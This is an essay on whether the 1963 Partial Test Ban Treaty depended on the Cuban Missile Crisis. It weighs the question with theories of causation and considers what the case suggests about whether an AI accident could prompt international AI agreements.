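# Would there have been a 1963 test ban without the Cuban Missile Crisis? Causes, counterfactuals and lessons for AI agreements

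## The missile crisis, the test ban and the claim that links them

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. American writers more often call it the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The three governments signed it nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when a confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. According to many accounts, the crisis frightened the leaders into making the treaty.

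That story now matters to people who hope that states will agree on limits to artificial intelligence. They ask whether a bad enough AI accident would lead governments to negotiate, and the test ban after Cuba is one of the few cases they can cite. The test ban's value as evidence depends on whether it would have come without the crisis.

### From Castle Bravo to the Moscow treaty

Public alarm about nuclear testing owed much to one American explosion, the Castle Bravo test of a thermonuclear device at Bikini atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of eight megatons, equal to eight million tons of TNT, but it yielded about fifteen, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after an explosion, spread far beyond the area they had planned for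 and sickened the people of a nearby atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died, and Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, have no doubt that radiation contributed to his death. The same year, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill" on testing. By 1959, radioactive deposits were turning up in wheat and milk in the northern United States.

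The Soviet Union included an end to testing in its disarmament proposals of May 1955, but for three years the Western powers would discuss a ban only together with other arms control measures. In March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was halting its own tests, and that summer scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to study whether violations of a ban could be detected. They concluded that a network of about 170 control posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT) and nine in ten underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year if the other two nuclear powers did the same. Negotiations on a comprehensive ban, which would cover all nuclear tests, including those underground, opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. After a few last Soviet tests in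 the first days of November, all three powers stopped testing.

This moratorium rested only on public statements. It held for nearly three years, even though France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had narrowed their differences, and they hoped that a summit in Paris would settle the rest. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended the chance of an agreement at the summit. On 30 August 1961, during a separate crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the next April. The four nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests in 1962, according to Kimball and Boese (2003) in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The Geneva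 conference had adjourned in January 1962 without a treaty, and a new committee of eighteen nations took over the subject in March.

The missile crisis ran from 16 to 28 October 1962. It began when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had stationed missiles in Cuba that could carry nuclear warheads to Washington. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and resisted military advisers who wanted an invasion. On 27 October an American pilot died when his U-2 was shot down over Cuba. That evening a Soviet naval officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent to launching a nuclear torpedo from a submarine under attack by American depth charges. The next day the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised that the United States would not invade Cuba, and he agreed privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both sides continued nuclear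 testing during the crisis. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and nuclear testing* (2012), published by the CTBTO, the organisation that prepares for a worldwide comprehensive test ban, lists four American and two Soviet tests between 18 and 28 October.

Kennedy and Khrushchev resumed discussing the test ban in private letters, and their governments spent the following months arguing over inspections. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the three powers would hold talks in Moscow. On 20 June American and Soviet representatives in Geneva signed a memorandum setting up the "hotline", a direct communications link between their capitals for emergencies. The memorandum took effect the same day and did not restrict weapons or tests. On 2 July Khrushchev said he was ready to accept a ban that allowed underground tests, which the Western powers had proposed in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The Moscow talks opened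 on 15 July and produced a text in ten days. The foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October 1963.

### What the treaty banned and what it left open

Under Article I, reproduced with the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, no party may set off a nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments, and each must stop others from doing so anywhere it controls. The quoted phrase covers peaceful explosions, such as those for excavation, because an outsider would have had trouble telling them from weapon tests. Parties also may not help or encourage anyone else to conduct such explosions.

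Underground testing remained legal provided that no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's border. In the preamble, the parties stated their aim of ending all tests "for all time", but they committed to no date or method for doing so. The treaty has no inspectors and does not limit the number or power of anyone's weapons. It has no expiry date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Each of the three original parties can veto any amendment. In 1988 six countries proposed an amendment to make the ban comprehensive, and the United States made clear at the resulting conference that it would block it.

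Each side believed it could detect nuclear explosions in the air, in space or under water from outside the other's territory. But a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake on instruments abroad. Inspectors had to visit the site to find out which it was, and the Soviet leadership regarded foreign inspectors as spies.

A ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and underwater avoided the quarrel over underground tests. It also let testing continue, and the number of tests rose after 1963. Kimball and Boese write that Kennedy won the consent of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests. France and China never signed, and France went on testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty credited to the missile crisis was therefore narrower than the words "test ban" suggest, because the superpowers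 stopped spreading fallout but kept developing bombs.

### The popular argument in four premises

The argument from the crisis to the treaty, and from the treaty to the present, needs four premises, but writers seldom state all of them.

1. The crisis changed what the leaders believed or wanted.
2. That change produced the concessions that made the treaty possible.
3. Without the crisis, those concessions would not have come.
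4. A comparable shock in another field would work the same way.

Most accounts state the first premise openly. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the two leaders realised after the crisis how near they had come to nuclear war, and both then sought to reduce tensions. In an anniversary post on its blog, Oxford University Press (2013) says the negotiators got serious about arms control only after Cuba. Accounts usually imply the second premise through the order in which they present events: the crisis, the letters, the speech, then Moscow. They rarely state the third premise outright, but some come close. *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022), a reassessment on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, says that the nuclear powers had not been keen on the treaty and that the crisis "made it possible, even necessary". If the crisis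 made the treaty possible, then the treaty was impossible without it, which is the third premise in its strongest form.

Other accounts emphasize different causes. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes the arms control scholars Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, who called the agreement "a direct response to growing public and scientific concern about environmental damage". On the same page the museum also calls the missile crisis an impetus for the treaty, so it evidently sees no conflict between the two explanations. In *Political Fallout*, the historian Toshihiro Higuchi likewise traces the treaty to the long international argument over fallout, and presents it as an arms control proposal that also became an anti-pollution measure. The State Department's history covers eight years of negotiation without naming the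 missile crisis, with only a general remark that progress rose and fell with East-West relations. An omission in a short official summary is weak evidence, but it does show that the treaty's history can be told coherently as one about verification.

The terms of the treaty fit the fallout explanation fairly well. Its preamble mentions the contamination of the environment, and it bans only the kinds of tests that caused most of that contamination. Nothing in it would have kept missiles out of Cuba. A defender of the popular argument can reply that after October 1962 the two leaders wanted almost any agreement as a sign that they could deal with each other, and that the test ban was the one nearest completion. That may be right, but the fallout campaign and years of negotiation at Geneva had brought the ban that close, so the crisis would be only one of the causes.

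Premise four applies the claim to the present. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, in *Threats of War, Chances for Peace*, credits Kennedy with turning the crisis into the beginning of arms control and finds "timely lessons for today" in the result. Writers on AI have also drawn on these months, but more cautiously. A Lawfare article proposes an American-Chinese hotline for AI incidents, modeled on the 1963 hotline, but does not use the test ban as a model. A post on The Option Space, a newsletter, calls the hotline and the test ban the "first responses" to the crisis. After surveying other disasters, however, it expresses doubt that AI "warning shots", events that make an extreme future risk vivid, would readily lead to international agreements.

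Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives more weight to the leaders' fear. He cites Kennedy's reported estimate of at least a one-in-three chance that the crisis would have led to nuclear war, and argues that beliefs this strong led states to accept international inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. He then assumes that states ready to negotiate over AI would see a comparable danger. The test ban fits this argument poorly, since Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection on Soviet soil in July 1963, less than a year after the crisis, and the treaty was agreed because it required none.

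### Why the order of events is not enough

The timing of the treaty doesn't show that the missile crisis caused it, because the timing fits several other explanations about as well. The popular argument is persuasive mostly because only nine months separated the two events, but the treaty also followed the record year of testing and a decade of protest over fallout. In March 1963 Kennedy said publicly that he feared a world of fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s. The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing was growing worse in the same months, and Burr and Montford report a belief on the American side that Khrushchev wanted the treaty as a means of isolating China.

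The evidence for both premises has gaps. Showing that the crisis changed Kennedy's mind requires knowing what he thought before it, and he had supported a test ban since 1956. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, remembered him after the crisis as "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known". This is useful evidence because Seaborg was in a position to compare Kennedy before and after the crisis, but it is a recollection and concerns only one of the two leaders. The dates fit the second premise poorly, because the crisis did not quickly bring Khrushchev to the concession that unlocked the treaty. He publicly accepted a ban that still allowed underground tests eight months after the crisis. Burr and Montford think the dangers of October increased both sides' interest in a test ban, but they also note that he rejected a limited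 agreement out of hand until the late spring of 1963.

The test ban talks supply counterexamples to the fourth premise. The U-2 affair of 1960 was a superpower crisis, and it wrecked the prospects of an agreement that had looked close. The testing moratorium ended amid the Berlin crisis of 1961. Neither crisis came as close to nuclear war as Cuba did, so one can argue that only a severe fright turns leaders towards agreement, but that is a further claim and it rests on a single case.

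The crisis cannot explain why the Western powers proposed a partial ban in 1959 and again in 1961, because both proposals came before it.

Unlike the first two premises, the third is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have followed if something had been different. The imagined change is called the antecedent, and the result said to follow from it is called the consequent. In the sentence "if there had been no missile crisis, there would have been no Partial Test Ban Treaty", the antecedent is the absence of the crisis and the consequent is the absence of the treaty. Because the crisis and the treaty both happened, no document from 1963 records what would have happened without the crisis. One has to argue for the claim from what people wanted and were doing at the time.

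The claim is also ambiguous. "No missile crisis" could mean that Khrushchev never sent the missiles, or that he sent them and Kennedy accepted them. The two men would have been on very different terms in 1963 depending on which happened. "No treaty" could mean none by August 1963, none while Kennedy and Khrushchev held office, or none ever. If the same three governments would have signed the same text in 1965, the claim is true if it means no treaty by August 1963 but false if it means no treaty ever.

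## What it means to say the crisis caused the treaty

To say there would have been no treaty without the crisis is to call the crisis a but-for cause, a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, describe the but-for test as the dominant one in modern philosophy, law and economics, but they think it is inadequate because a factor can help cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. A historian can therefore believe that the treaty would have happened without the crisis and still count the crisis as one of its causes.

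### Lewis's account and the broken bottle

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known version of the but-for idea in *Causation* (1973). He judges counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C resembles the actual world more than any world with A but without C does. One event then depends causally on another if both happened and the first would not have happened without the second.

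To remove an event from history, Lewis normally leaves the past unchanged until just before the event and makes the change there. For the missile crisis, this means keeping Khrushchev as he was, with four years of failed talks behind him, and asking what he and Kennedy would have done next. It rules out what philosophers call backtracking, such as reasoning that without the crisis Khrushchev must have been more cautious all along and so would have signed a treaty in 1962.

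The but-for test runs into trouble when an outcome would have happened even without one of its causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, hard enough to break it. If both rocks hit at the same instant, the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, and it would have shattered without Billy's. The test therefore counts neither throw as a cause, even though the rocks broke the bottle. Philosophers call this symmetric overdetermination. Now suppose Suzy throws a little earlier, so her rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. Nearly everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. But the bottle would still have shattered without her throw, so the test again fails to count it as a cause. This is called preemption, because one cause brings about the outcome before a backup can.

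Lewis saw the problem of preemption in 1973 and answered it by defining causation as a chain of dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates his answer with two assassins. One shoots and kills a dictator, and the other holds back when he sees her pull the trigger. The death does not depend on her taking aim, because he would have fired if she had not. But her bullet in mid-flight depends on her taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet because the second assassin has by then given up, so she counts as the killer under Lewis's definition.

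It does not help with Suzy, because Billy's rock is already on its way while hers is in the air, so the shattering never depends on her rock alone. Lewis declined to use rocks that land together as test cases, saying he had no "firm naive opinions about them".

Both patterns could fit the treaty. Suppose the crisis led to the private letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the letters led to the Moscow talks, but diplomats in Geneva could have reached the same text on their own. If the diplomats held back once the leaders took over, they resemble the second assassin, and a chain of dependence runs from the crisis to the treaty. If they kept working as hard as before and the Moscow talks merely finished first, they resemble Billy, and there is no complete chain.

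### Causes as parts of a sufficient set

Other theories focus on whether a factor was part of a combination that was sufficient to produce the outcome. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. But the three together were sufficient, and the other two would not have been without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

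The crisis is a reasonable candidate for an INUS condition of the treaty. It could not have produced the treaty alone, because the leaders also needed a type of ban that required no inspectors, confidence that they could detect atmospheric tests from abroad, and Soviet willingness to leave underground testing aside. The crisis was an INUS condition if these other factors were sufficient with it but not without it.

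Mackie adds that when the experts blame the short circuit, they usually also mean that no other sufficient condition was present in the house at the time. The popular argument must therefore also rule out other sufficient conditions for the treaty. If the fallout campaign and Soviet policy were already enough for a treaty, the crisis could still belong to some sufficient combination, but saying "the crisis caused the treaty" would claim too much.

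The legal scholar Richard Wright dropped that requirement. In 1985 he defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS, building on Mackie and on the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, as *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call his work the most successful and influential of its kind in recent years. When the two rocks land together, Suzy's throw is a necessary element of a sufficient set that includes the intact bottle but not Billy's throw. Billy's throw is necessary to a matching set, so both count as causes. The test appeals to courts because otherwise each of two wrongdoers could escape liability by blaming the other.

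Preemption is harder for the NESS test. Billy's late throw also seems to belong to a set of conditions that was enough to break the bottle. Lewis (2000) raises this difficulty against simple theories of causation in *Causation as Influence*. Wright, in *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, ties the test to laws of nature and how they were instantiated in the particular situation. On that reading, Billy's throw fails the test because his rock never struck an intact bottle, so the process was never completed. Similarly, a pressure that might have led to a test ban counts as a cause of the treaty only if its effects reached the people who made the decision.

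Fire investigators know from many other fires what is enough to set a house alight, but there is only one Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists unrepeatable cases among the standing problems for theories of causation based on regularities. A historian who says that some combination of pressures "would have sufficed" therefore has to support the claim by showing what the decision makers wanted and were ready to accept.

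### Three pressures and five rules

A small model shows how much the crisis's causal role depends on which combinations of pressures were enough to produce a treaty. The model includes the missile crisis, public protest over fallout, and a Soviet interest in a settlement with the West. Each pressure is either present or absent, and all three were present in 1963. The rules below are illustrative, and nobody has measured which of them held.

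| What it takes to get a treaty | Is the crisis a but-for cause? | Are protest and Soviet interest but-for causes? | Which pressures pass the NESS test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one pressure | No | No | All three |
| Any two pressures | No | No | All three |
| The crisis plus either of the others | Yes | No | All three |
| All three pressures | Yes | Yes | All three |
| Protest plus Soviet interest, with the crisis irrelevant | No | Yes | Protest and Soviet interest |

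If all three pressures were present but any two were enough to produce the treaty, none of them was a but-for cause. Without the crisis, for example, protest and Soviet interest would still have produced it. Each pressure still passes the NESS test, because it is a necessary part of a sufficient pair. The crisis and protest are sufficient together, but protest alone is not. If instead all three pressures were needed, there is only one sufficient set, and removing any one of them would have prevented the treaty.

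The crisis passes the NESS test under four of the five rules but is a but-for cause under only two. Showing that it contributed to the treaty therefore does not show that the treaty would have failed without it. Under those two rules, protest and Soviet interest would not have been enough by themselves. Testing the popular argument requires finding out whether they would have been, and most of the relevant evidence dates from before October 1962.

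In the model, the three pressures are independent, but they may not have been in reality. If any two suffice, but the Soviet interest in a settlement came from fear caused by the crisis, then removing the crisis also removes the Soviet interest and leaves only protest, which is not enough. The crisis is then a but-for cause, even though the rule that any two suffice has not changed.

Mackie gives a similar example from cricket. A wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman is injured, so he does not bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either failure would have lost the match, but both resulted from the injury, and without it the team would have won. Similarly, the treaty could have had many causes and still have depended on the crisis, if the crisis led to most of them.

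### Writing the dependence down

Computer scientists and philosophers now usually handle such cases with structural equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the present form of the method to a book by Judea Pearl in 2000. Each event becomes a variable with the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and each equation states how one variable depends on others. For the preempted throw, the equations are:

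- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Joseph Halpern and Pearl test whether Suzy's throw was a cause by removing it while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. The bottle then survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not, because the bottle still breaks if his throw is removed and Suzy's hit is held fixed. When both rocks land together, holding the actual facts fixed is not enough. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore allows the analyst to suppose that one throw did not happen and ask whether the other then makes a difference.

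The same reasoning applies to the pressures behind the treaty. Without protest, both the crisis and Soviet interest would have been necessary, so removing the crisis would have prevented the treaty. The crisis therefore counts as an actual cause, even though in the real circumstances the treaty would have happened without it.

Adding intermediate steps to a model can change which events count as causes. Suppose, again for illustration, that the crisis opened negotiations through the leaders' private letters, while older pressures were driving slower talks in Geneva that would have produced a treaty only if the letters had not. In a model containing only the crisis, the older pressures and the treaty, the first two are like rocks landing together, and both count as causes. If the model also includes the letters and the Geneva talks, the older pressures are like Billy, whose rock arrives too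 late, and only the crisis counts. Halpern and Hitchcock ask that a good model be stable, meaning that adding variables should not overturn its results. By that standard, a model that goes straight from the crisis in October 1962 to the treaty in August 1963 cannot settle what caused the treaty.

### Influence, and "rather than what?"

Lewis revised his theory in *Causation as Influence* (2000) to consider more than whether one event would have happened without another. In the revised theory, one event influences another if a range of modest changes to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second happened. In an example he credits to Bas van Fraassen, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. Either order would have been enough. But soldiers obey the senior officer, so the major's order is the cause. They would have retreated if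 the major had shouted "Retreat!", while a different shout from the sergeant would have made almost no difference.

This suggests varying each pressure in turn. The content of the treaty closely follows the fallout problem. If underground explosions had spread as much radioactive debris as atmospheric ones, a ban that exempted them would have been hard to defend to protesters. If the crisis had ended a week earlier, or had taken place in Berlin instead of Cuba, the treaty would not obviously have covered different environments. If the crisis had any influence, it more likely affected whether the leaders signed at all, or when, and the claim that it brought the signing forward raises problems of its own.

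Influence comes in degrees, so one can ask whether the crisis was more of a cause than the protests. Lewis thought that such comparisons make rough sense, but Goh (2020) argues that Lewis's theory does not properly account for degrees of causation. The treaty illustrates the difficulty, because we have no common scale for comparing an influence on its text with an influence on its date.

The philosophers Cei Maslen, Jonathan Schaffer and Robert Northcott have each defended another repair, which treats causal statements as incomplete unless they specify the alternatives. In Schaffer's version, the full statement is that one event rather than another caused one effect rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill from an allergy. Stealing the cake rather than leaving empty-handed made her ill, but stealing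 it rather than paying for it did not.

"The crisis caused the treaty" can mean several things, depending on which alternatives we compare, and some are much better supported than others. The crisis ending peacefully, rather than in nuclear war, almost certainly made the difference between a treaty and no treaty, but that doesn't help the popular argument. It is doubtful that the confrontation had to be over Cuba, since an equally frightening one over Berlin might have had the same effect. The crisis also does little to explain why the leaders agreed on a partial ban rather than a comprehensive one. The dispute over inspecting underground explosions explains that better, and it was already years old by October 1962. The popular argument depends on a fourth claim, that the crisis led to a treaty in 1963 and that there would have been none at that time if the autumn had passed without missiles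 in Cuba. This claim is the hardest of the four to judge.

### Producing an outcome and making a difference to it

The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, thinks some of these disputes arise because "cause" has two meanings. One is dependence, the but-for relation. The other, which he calls production, is what people mean when they say that one event helped bring about another. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering does not depend on it.

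The crisis could have produced the treaty even if a treaty was coming anyway. A historian may be able to trace the steps from the crisis to Moscow through the leaders' private letters, and those steps would still be how the treaty came about. The treaty could also have depended on something that did not produce it. It probably depended on there being no repeat of the 1960 U-2 affair during the talks, but nobody would say that the absence of a downed plane produced the text. The crisis itself may have worked partly by removing obstacles. If it persuaded Khrushchev to stop pressing the West over Berlin, and a new Berlin crisis would have wrecked the negotiations, then the treaty depended on the Cuban crisis even if that crisis gave neither side a reason to sign.

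Historians mostly look for production. Lewis observes that they trace causal chains and conclude that the earlier events caused the later ones, because historical counterfactuals over any length of time become too speculative to support much knowledge. That is a fair defence of their practice, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whether a new shock would change what governments do. That question is about dependence, which a well-documented chain from the crisis to the treaty cannot establish. In *Causal Reality*, Strevens points out that if Hall is right, everyday and scientific talk about causes is ambiguous. Strevens himself thinks that people are discussing a single causal reality at two levels.

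The thirteen-day crisis and the negotiated treaty were each made up of many smaller events. In *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis describes piecemeal causation, in which parts of one long process can cause parts of another even though the second process as a whole does not depend on the first as a whole. Coming close to war might have affected the tone of Kennedy's June 1963 speech, and settling the crisis by letter might have affected how the leaders negotiated, without either being responsible for the treaty as a whole.

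None of these theories is generally accepted. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual accounts fail in principle, because the strategy they use to handle overdetermination and preemption gives wrong answers in some other cases. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that no existing account completely reduces causation to something else, but that several help to distinguish useful concepts, such as a total cause and a contributing cause. Such distinctions are most of what we need from these theories to study a historical case.

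### Do these theories make causes too cheap?

A critic can object that if a cause no longer has to be a but-for cause, almost anything qualifies. Chains of dependence are long, and Lewis holds that the first event in a chain is a cause of the last. The discovery of fission and Khrushchev's birth would then be causes of the test ban. An event that made a treaty harder to reach might count as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hiker who sees a boulder falling towards him, ducks, and walks on. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking allowed him to keep walking, but it seems perverse to say that the boulder caused him to keep walking. If the crisis nearly ended all hope of a treaty, and the two leaders responded by working harder for one, the crisis would be related to the treaty much as the boulder is to the walk.

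The but-for test is open to the same objection. If the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov had agreed to launch the nuclear torpedo, there might well have been a nuclear war and no treaty. His refusal is more plausibly a but-for cause of the Partial Test Ban Treaty than most events are, yet it would look odd in a list of the treaty's causes.

Lewis and Hall reply that these are causes and that people have good reasons for leaving them out. Lewis accepts that a person's birth is a cause of their death, but says this is too obvious to mention. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* quotes a passage in which Hall considers the big bang as a cause of today's snowfall. Nobody would cite it if asked about the snow, he says, because people ordinarily reserve the word "cause" for salient causes. Which causes are salient depends on who is asking, so a biographer of Arkhipov would mention him.

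Other philosophers think that singling out some factors as causes is part of causation itself. If a gardener fails to water someone's flowers and they die, most people blame the gardener and not the Queen, who did not water them either. One proposal is that causes must depart from what is normal. The missile crisis was abnormal, which may be part of why it comes to mind before the ten years of protest and negotiation. The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer suspect that favouring abnormal causes is a bias in human judgement, since people find it easier to imagine alternatives to unusual events.

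The reply successfully defends the theories, but it weakens the popular argument. If an event can count as a cause this easily, then "the crisis was a cause of the treaty" is probably true but not very informative. Anyone who wants to draw a lesson from it needs evidence for a stronger claim, such as that the treaty would not have happened without the crisis.

### Four situations behind the word "overdetermined"

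An outcome is overdetermined when it has more causes than it needs, so that it would still happen if one were removed. People also use the word loosely for any event with many causes, which treats as the same four situations in which the crisis would have played quite different roles.

In symmetric overdetermination, the crisis and the older pressures were each enough to produce the treaty, and each had its full effect. Without the crisis, the treaty would still have come at about the same time. We would expect to find officials recommending the same terms before October 1962 for reasons unrelated to any crisis, and leaders ready to act on the advice. Papers from 1963 would show the fear of war and the older reasons influencing decisions independently.

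In a case of preemption, too, there would still have been a treaty without the crisis, but the historical record should look different. One process runs to completion and another stops short, so the historian needs evidence of the second, such as a separate initiative towards the same text that officials shelved when the Moscow talks succeeded. Because a backup is easy to imagine afterwards, a claim that one existed deserves little weight unless somebody was working on it at the time.

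If the treaty required all of the pressures together, attempts to reach one should have failed whenever a pressure was missing. Earlier Western offers of a partial ban did fail, although the public was already alarmed about fallout, so something missing then was present by July 1963. The crisis is only one possible explanation, since the Soviet quarrel with China had also grown worse. The earlier failures alone cannot show which change mattered.

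The remaining possibility is that protest and negotiation were background causes that had made a treaty possible, and the crisis triggered it. Mackie's idea of a causal field, the range of cases that a causal question takes for granted, is useful here. "What causes influenza?" can mean why human beings ever catch it, or why some people exposed to the virus fall ill and others do not. Similarly, one can ask why the nuclear powers ever restricted testing, and answer with fallout. Or one can ask why they agreed in 1963, when a workable type of ban had been available since 1959, and perhaps answer with the crisis.

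A trigger, like a jointly necessary pressure, is a cause without which the event would not have happened when it did, but another shock could have taken a trigger's place. Evidence for a trigger would include pressure that was visibly building beforehand, a prompt response to the shock, and other likely events that could have had the same effect. Khrushchev delayed for eight months, which counts somewhat against a simple trigger but not against a slow one. If the crisis was a trigger that something else would soon have replaced, there would have been no treaty in August 1963 without it, but a test ban could still have been reached some time in the 1960s.

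## Pressures for a partial ban before October 1962

A claim that the treaty would have come without the crisis needs evidence that somebody was already working towards it, and the United States and Britain were. On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the crisis began, they presented a draft in Geneva that would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water (*Draft treaty*, 1962). Most of its requirements reappeared in the treaty of August 1963. The draft was the third such Western offer, and the Soviet Union had refused the first two.

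### The offers of 1959 and 1961

The idea of a partial ban started with people who wanted to keep testing. At the beginning of 1959, new American data suggested, wrongly, that underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until scientists had solved the detection problem. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told him this was politically impossible. The papers collected by Burr and Montford show that Dulles feared the Soviet Union would use such a proposal to break off the talks and leave the United States with the blame.

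By the spring of 1959 the talks had stalled over a Soviet demand for a veto over inspections, and McCone's idea looked better. On 13 April Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a ban on tests in the atmosphere up to an altitude of 50 kilometres, with further negotiations to widen it. Khrushchev refused and insisted on a comprehensive ban, but he offered a compromise on the veto by suggesting that the powers agree on a fixed number of inspection visits.

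The near-agreement of 1960 was broader. The United States proposed to ban all tests except underground explosions below a certain seismic magnitude, equivalent to about 20 kilotons. The Soviet government accepted on condition that nobody conducted these smaller tests while scientists worked on ways to detect them, and Eisenhower agreed to a one-year pause. So the United States had once been willing to combine a treaty with an uninspected moratorium on some underground tests. The bargain lapsed after the U-2 affair.

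Kennedy and Macmillan, the British prime minister, made the next partial offer on 3 September 1961, two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing. They proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, which each country would monitor with its own instruments. Khrushchev refused on 9 September. According to an American chronology in the nuclear archive of the human rights group ICAAD, he called the offer a "dishonest deal" because the United States had been preparing to test underground and could keep improving its weapons there. He also complained that France's test results went to the whole of NATO.

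Kennedy had not waited for this answer before ordering American underground tests to resume on 5 September, after a third Soviet test. In his letter to Macmillan that day, published in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, he described the continuing Soviet tests as "the only answer to our proposal". The order was consistent with the offer, which did not cover underground tests. But in late August Kennedy had told his ambassador in India that he expected Moscow to rebuff any new initiative, which makes the offer weaker evidence of what his government would have signed.

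In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a ban in the same three environments, without inspectors, if all sides also stopped testing underground for an indefinite period while they worked out a control system. The Western powers rejected this early in 1962. By then both sides had proposed a ban covering these environments, but they disagreed about whether to suspend underground tests in the meantime.

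### The draft of August 1962 and the treaty of 1963

In July 1962 Kennedy's senior arms control officials decided to try a new comprehensive draft, and they closely examined an atmospheric ban as a "fall-back position". The comprehensive and partial drafts went to Geneva together on 27 August, and the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, explained them the next day. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962), he said his government preferred the comprehensive draft, which needed compulsory inspections, but was ready to sign either. The partial draft, as Dean described it, compares with the treaty as follows.

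| | Partial draft, August 1962 | Treaty, August 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments covered | Atmosphere, outer space, under water | The same |
| Underground tests | Legal if no radioactive debris is present outside the testing state's territory | The same |
| International inspection | None | None |
| Explosions covered | Nuclear weapon tests | Weapon tests and any other nuclear explosion |
| Grounds for leaving | A violation by another party, or a test by an outside or unidentified state that endangers the leaving party's security | Extraordinary events that endanger the leaving party's supreme interests |
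| Procedure for leaving | Request a conference, give reasons, then give notice | Three months' notice |
| Start of the ban | A cut-off date for the parties to agree | Entry into force |

The parties made the treaty easier to leave and extended the ban to peaceful explosions. They also gave it a grander preamble, in which they proclaim general and complete disarmament as their "principal aim" (Centre for International Law, *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, 1963). But the central bargain did not change. Dean's account of the rule on debris matches the official text in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1964) almost word for word.

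The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected both drafts at the same meeting. Burr and Montford attribute the rejection to Soviet dislike of outside inspection and international control posts, which explains his answer only to the comprehensive draft, since the partial draft contained neither. He objected that the partial draft would make underground testing legal and give the Western powers a "loophole" for continuing the arms race. He quoted Dean's statement that even small underground tests could yield new tactical weapons and perhaps a pure fusion bomb. The British delegate, Joseph Godber, replied with an analogy about four unmarried mothers, three of whom the committee could marry off at once while it kept looking for the fourth father, but Kuznetsov said the analogy was out of place.

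Dean would not accept a moratorium on underground tests either. He said an uninspected moratorium was no different from an uninspected treaty, and the Soviet Union had ended the last moratorium when it suited Soviet interests.

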